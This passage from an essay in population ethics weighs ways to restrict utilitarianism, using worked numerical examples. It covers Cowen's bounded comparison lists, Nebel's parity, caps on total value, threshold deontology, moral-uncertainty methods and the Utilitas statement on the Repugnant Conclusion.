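In *Resolving The Repugnant Conclusion* (2001, published 2004), Cowen worked out a more exact restriction. He noted that Parfit first decides how good the drab lives are and then chooses a population large enough to outweigh the excellent ones. Cowen thinks the chosen number functions like an infinity. Most philosophers distrust Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because any chance of infinite bliss outweighs any finite loss. Cowen therefore thinks we may also distrust an argument that lets someone pick a larger number whenever they need one.

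He proposes that we list the populations we are willing to compare, including a largest one, before we compare any of them. One of his pairs is 50 billion people at an average of 800 and 40 trillion people at 0.3:

50 billion × 800 = 40 trillion

40 trillion × 0.3 = 12 trillion

The smaller population has the higher total. More than 133 trillion people at 0.3 would reverse this, but a list that stops at 100 trillion people excludes that population. The restriction doesn't solve the whole problem, because 100 trillion people at 0.5 would still have a higher total than the 50 billion. Cowen accepts that the Repugnant Conclusion might still arise on a limited list, though it no longer has to.

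To rule it out completely, Cowen adds that the value of one thing depends partly on how we would regard a great many of them, even if they will never exist. Parents who imagine having ten children expect that each would still be special, which shows how much they value a child. Imagining a world full of mediocre hot dogs makes us value each one less, and Cowen suggests that barely worthwhile lives are more like the hot dogs. Suppose the largest population on the list is 10¹⁵, and the rival population is ten billion people at 100 each, for a total of 10¹². For the rival population to be better, each barely worthwhile life must be worth less than 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁵ = 0.001.

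But this makes the value of a life depend on the length of a list. If someone extends the list to 10¹⁸ people, each drab life must be worth less than 0.000001, although nothing in those lives has changed. Cowen replies that in that case the first list was too short. But then we can't know what a life is worth until we know every comparison that anyone will consider. The method also derives the value of the lives in the large population from the judgement that this population is worse, so these values can't support that judgement. Cowen admits that he has no conclusive argument for the values and wants only to show that a consistent way out exists.

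In 1996 Cowen had called giving up universal domain a surrender. He argued that the Repugnant Conclusion seems repugnant only because we think we can compare the two worlds. If they were truly incomparable, he wrote, "no question of repugnance would have arisen". His later proposal partly avoids this criticism because it still ranks every population on the list and puts the drab ones lower. The criticism still applies to the official if she says only that utilitarianism fails to apply to such large populations. Her judgement that the drab world is worse then no longer conflicts with utilitarianism, but she needs some other reason to hold it.

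### Leaving some options unranked

McLaughlin suggests that some values have no common measure. If we keep adding well-being to the worse of two options, the two eventually become incomparable, as in Nebel's answer to the Repugnant Conclusion. More well-being still counts for something, but never enough to make the worse option better than the other. The official can then treat utilitarianism as a useful model for weighing costs against benefits, and rely on judgement when very different values conflict. McLaughlin is more than 60% confident that something like this is right.

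*Incommensurability in Population Ethics* (Nebel 2015) gives an example of two things that are neither equal nor ranked. Perhaps neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius. If they had been exactly equal, a slightly better Bach, one who had lived to finish *The Art of Fugue*, would have been a greater genius than Einstein, which seems wrong. Yet both were greater geniuses than many other scientists and composers, so a rough comparison is possible. Nebel follows the philosopher Ruth Chang in calling this relation parity.

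Nebel argues that two options can be on a par only if each is better than the other in some way. Jean-Paul Sartre's student faced such a conflict when he had to choose between fighting in the Second World War and caring for his mother. Some philosophers have proposed that adding people whose well-being falls within some range, such as 0 to 5, makes a world neither better nor worse. Nebel agrees with the philosopher John Broome that this is arbitrary, because adding people with good lives doesn't seem to make the world worse in any way. So the official can't declare that populations above ten trillion are impossible to rank only because they are so large. She has to identify a conflict, such as one between a large amount of mild pleasure and the friendship and knowledge that the drab lives lack.

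Even then, if neither world is better, she can deny that the drab world is an improvement, but she can't call it worse, as she wanted to. She could also make a series of choices that leaves everyone worse off. Suppose A is a population of excellent lives, A− is the same population with slightly less well-being, and Z is an enormous drab population that she can't rank against either. If she feels free to swap unranked options, she may exchange A for Z and then Z for A−, which is clearly worse than A. To prevent this, she has to remember that she gave up A and refuse the second exchange.

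Readers of McLaughlin's post made good objections. One saw three choices: act without principles, accept the absurd implications, or use principles and abandon them when the implications become too crazy. McLaughlin replied that there are many versions of the last choice, and that no further principle could tell us when to abandon a principle, because the further principle would have extreme cases of its own. Another reader asked why a principle has to guide us in most situations rather than just many. This objection is strong in the official's case, since she will never have to choose between populations of trillions.

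### Capping the value of utility

The official could keep a complete ranking by limiting how much well-being can add to the value of a world. But then, as in the example of the thriving galaxy, the value of helping people depends on strangers who never affect them, and this can change what she should do. Suppose again that U units of well-being contribute 100U/(U + 1,000) points. The people of a remote island have 1,000 units between them, and the official can save either the islanders or an empty library worth 1 point.

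| Well-being elsewhere | Points the islanders add | Better to save |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | The islanders |
| 9,000 | 0.91 | The library |
| 99,000 | 0.01 | The library |

Cowen pointed out in 1996 that correcting an error in the census would have the same effect, since it would change how much everyone's life was worth. By 2001 he thought this was a good reason to reject caps.

Capping the value of happiness causes another problem when some people are miserable. Suppose happiness can add at most 100 points to a world's value, while each miserable life subtracts 1 point, with no limit on the total. In a world of a trillion people where all but one in a billion are happy, a thousand are miserable, so the world's value is at most 100 − 1,000 = −900. The cap therefore implies that it would be better if this world didn't exist. Capping misery too would avoid that result, but then torturing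 one more person would hardly matter in a world that already contained enough torture.

A cap also doesn't always prevent reckless gambles. Under the formula above, someone who starts with 10 units of well-being should press Hurka's button twice, each time taking a 49% risk of destroying everything, before the cap makes a third press a bad bet. MacAskill said in 2022 that to refuse such a bet because of an upper limit, you would have to believe that the future is already close to that limit, which he guessed would be hard to defend.

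In April 2026 MacAskill nevertheless proposed a theory with an upper limit on total value. *The Saturation View*, a Forethought draft that grew out of his work with Tarsney, makes the value of an additional life depend on how many similar lives there are. Barely worthwhile lives can cover only a small part of the range of possible experiences, so no number of them can be better than a varied population of excellent lives. Because total value is limited, no gamble with a tiny chance of success can have an unlimited expected value.

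This makes the dependence on strangers less troubling. In a simplified version, each kind of life has its own cap, and n units of well-being from that kind contribute 50n/(n + 1,000) points. If people elsewhere have 99,000 units, the islanders' 1,000 units add 25 points when the two groups live very differently, but only about 0.005 when they live in much the same way. So the official still can't know how much the islanders matter until she knows whether distant strangers resemble them.

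A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why there should be a ceiling, when a logarithm would also make each additional life count for less. The landscape explains why near-copies of existing lives might matter less, but not why there is a limit to how bright one spot can become. That limit needs a justification beyond avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion.

### Constraints that yield at a threshold

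A cap doesn't help with Transplant, where only six lives are at stake. For such cases the official could add a constraint against killing that no longer applies when killing would save enough lives. She might want both, because the constraint limits utilitarian reasoning when the numbers are small and the cap limits it when they are large.

In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Hurd (2018) discusses Larry Alexander's worry that such thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary". Alexander thinks deontologists add them to avoid devastating counterexamples, although nothing else in their theory supports a threshold. Hurd thinks that whether Alexander is right depends on a more basic question about deontology.

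Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives. If 999 miners are trapped, and the only way to save them would kill a bystander, the rescuers must let them die. But if one more person climbs down into the mine, the rescuers may kill the bystander and save everyone else. It is strange that someone could make a killing permissible by putting himself in danger.

If the official chose the number by asking people when they would accept the killing, their answers would vary, and an average would describe opinion without explaining why killing becomes right at that point. She could instead treat the constraint as a weight, so that killing one person counts as much as 1,000 deaths. Killing to save five people then falls 995 lives short of being justified, killing to save 999 falls one short, and killing to save 1,001 is only just justified. Moving the threshold to 990 would make little difference to how wrong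 any of these acts is. The extra miner matters less too, because he turns a killing that was almost justified into one that barely is.

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, a 2025 paper, defends a similar idea about which beings matter morally. It rejects the common reply that a threshold is merely vague, not arbitrary, and proposes that thresholds mark moderate shifts in status, not radical ones. A threshold on killing is likewise easier to accept if it marks a moderate shift. But once the constraint is only a heavy weight, people who think the patient's life was never the surgeon's to trade will say the official has left out what they care about. The official also still has to explain why the weight is 1,000 and not 100.

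### Spreading confidence over several theories

MacAskill gives some credence to several moral theories and looks for a compromise between them. He says he is neither a utilitarian nor a pluralist. When Cowen objected that his approach was just pluralism, MacAskill answered that the moral truth might be quite simple even though he doesn't know what it is.

One way to find a compromise is to calculate an act's expected value, with our credence in each moral theory taking the place of a probability. Suppose the official is 99% confident in a theory on which a certain killing is worth −1,000 and 1% confident in utilitarianism, on which it is worth +1,000,000 because of the lives it saves:

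0.01 × 1,000,000 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 10,000 − 990 = +9,010

She should therefore do what she is 99% sure is wrong. In this example, she would follow utilitarianism whenever the gain exceeds 99,000 units. If the gain were 10¹⁵ units, a one-in-a-billion credence in utilitarianism would be enough. This is fanaticism again, caused by an improbable moral theory instead of an improbable prize.

The calculation assumes that both theories measure value on the same scale. Some readers told McLaughlin that other methods, such as variance voting, avoid this assumption. Variance voting rescales the theories so that their values have the same spread across the available options. When the only options are killing and not killing, the rescaled difference in value between them is the same size under each theory, so the 99% outweighs the 1% however many lives are at stake.

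The drawback of rescaling is that an option nobody wants can change the result. For simplicity, suppose we rescale each theory so that its worst available option scores 0 and its best scores 1. The official has 60% credence in one theory and 40% in another.

| Option | Value on the 60% theory | Value on the 40% theory | Score with A and B only | Score with C added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
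| B | 0 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| C | −90 | 0 | not available | 0 |

A wins when only A and B are available. Adding C, which is terrible on one theory and no better than A on the other, makes B win. This happens because C makes the difference between A and B small on the 60% theory's scale. Variance voting has the same feature, and McLaughlin also doubts that it can handle an unlimited range of options.

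A moral parliament is meant to stop one theory from dominating without putting all the theories on a common scale. We imagine that each theory gets delegates in proportion to our credence in it, and that the delegates bargain and vote. If there are 100 delegates and our credence in utilitarianism is 1%, it gets one delegate, who can't outvote the other 99 however much is at stake. She can still trade, though, and might support the others on 99 small matters in return for a modest programme to reduce the risk of human extinction.

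The results depend on how the delegates bargain and on which decisions they consider together. If they face a single decision, the utilitarian has nothing to trade. Some forms of bargaining also fail to prevent fanaticism. McLaughlin cites a study by Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who concluded that a method based on John Nash's theory of bargaining is "not completely immune" to it. McLaughlin also thinks that moral parliaments fail to rank every option, so someone who relies on one has already given up universal domain. McLaughlin therefore asks why we shouldn't allow unrankable options within morality itself. A reader replied that the reasons to doubt that we can compare whole theories may not apply to the considerations within one theory.

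Compromise can also delay an absurd result without preventing it. MacAskill said that because he gives weight to several moral views, he would want considerably better odds than 51 to 49 before gambling with the world. Cowen offered him odds of 90 to 10, but with 200 rounds. The chance of surviving all 200 is 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in ten billion.

### Whether anyone has to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion

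Some of these devices may be unnecessary. In 2021, 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers, including Zuber and Venkatesh, published a joint statement in *Utilitas* called *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* They hold that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and that its other features may be decisive. They also see no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent just because the conclusion follows from many plausible principles. They neither endorse nor reject the conclusion, and they leave open whether avoiding it counts in a theory's favour.

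The signatories disagree about why this is so. Some distrust intuitions about huge numbers, while others doubt that "a life barely worth living" has a clear meaning. Others point out that theories famous for avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion have similar implications when we add people to an existing population. Suppose a million people in the past lived in torment, at −100 each, and we can add either a thousand people at 100 or a trillion at 0.01. The overall average would be about −99.8 with the first choice and about +0.01 with the second, so ranking populations by average well-being also favours adding the trillion people at 0.01.

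Other signatories think the question may have little practical importance. They cite *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* (Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears, 2020) for the possibility that theories that imply the conclusion and theories that avoid it support the same choice in every decision people actually face. That may be true of many policies, but it is less likely for decisions about human extinction. MacAskill thinks trillions upon trillions of future lives are at stake in those decisions, and population theories differ sharply over how much it matters whether such lives ever begin.

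If Zuber and colleagues are right, the official has less reason to limit the theory's range just to exclude the Repugnant Conclusion. But their statement doesn't give her a reason to accept that conclusion, and it isn't relevant to Transplant or Hurka's button.

### Whether a line needs an exact place

To answer the charge of arbitrariness, McLaughlin borrows an argument from Bernard Williams. There can be a principled reason to draw a line somewhere even if there is none for drawing it in any particular place. For example, nobody can show that people become fit to vote on their eighteenth birthday, but a country needs some voting age, and 18 is better than 5 or 50.

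This reply is convincing if the official wants a decision procedure. She could require an ethics committee to review any plan whose benefits depend on a probability below one in a million. Little would go wrong if she chose one in two million instead.

If she wants a criterion of rightness, she can't choose the line for convenience, because agreeing on a number doesn't make a killing right. But she doesn't need to know exactly where the line is. It may have an exact place that nobody can discover, it may have no exact place, or wrongness may fade gradually. In each case she can be confident that saving five lives doesn't justify a killing, even if she isn't sure about five thousand. So MacAskill's question about whether the arithmetic fails at a thousand lives or a million doesn't refute her view.

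His better objection was that nothing seems to change as the numbers grow. An answer could resemble an engineer's account of a spring, which stretches in proportion to the weight on it, but only up to a limit. The engineer can be sure there is a limit without knowing exactly where it is, because she knows that metal eventually bends for good and she can test other springs until they fail. To be equally sure that utilitarianism has a limit, the official needs to know what changes there, and "the numbers are too big" doesn't explain that. She could point to another good that begins to collapse, as fairness does in the W and D model, or to a right that someone would have to violate.

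McLaughlin similarly complains that effective altruists have no good account of when maximising is appropriate. They sometimes say, following Parfit, that our moral ideas developed in small communities where nobody could affect millions of people, so we now pay too little attention to scale. McLaughlin thinks this might be true but calls it a conjecture. Even if it is true, it gives us reason to distrust our habits when the numbers are large, but no reason to distrust utilitarianism.

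The official should therefore pay less attention to size than Cowen's phrase "mid-scale" suggests. If a programme to vaccinate 500 million children is voluntary and the vaccine is safe, she has no special reason to stop adding up the benefits. But a plan to take organs from just ten unwilling patients is already outside the range in which she trusts the theory.
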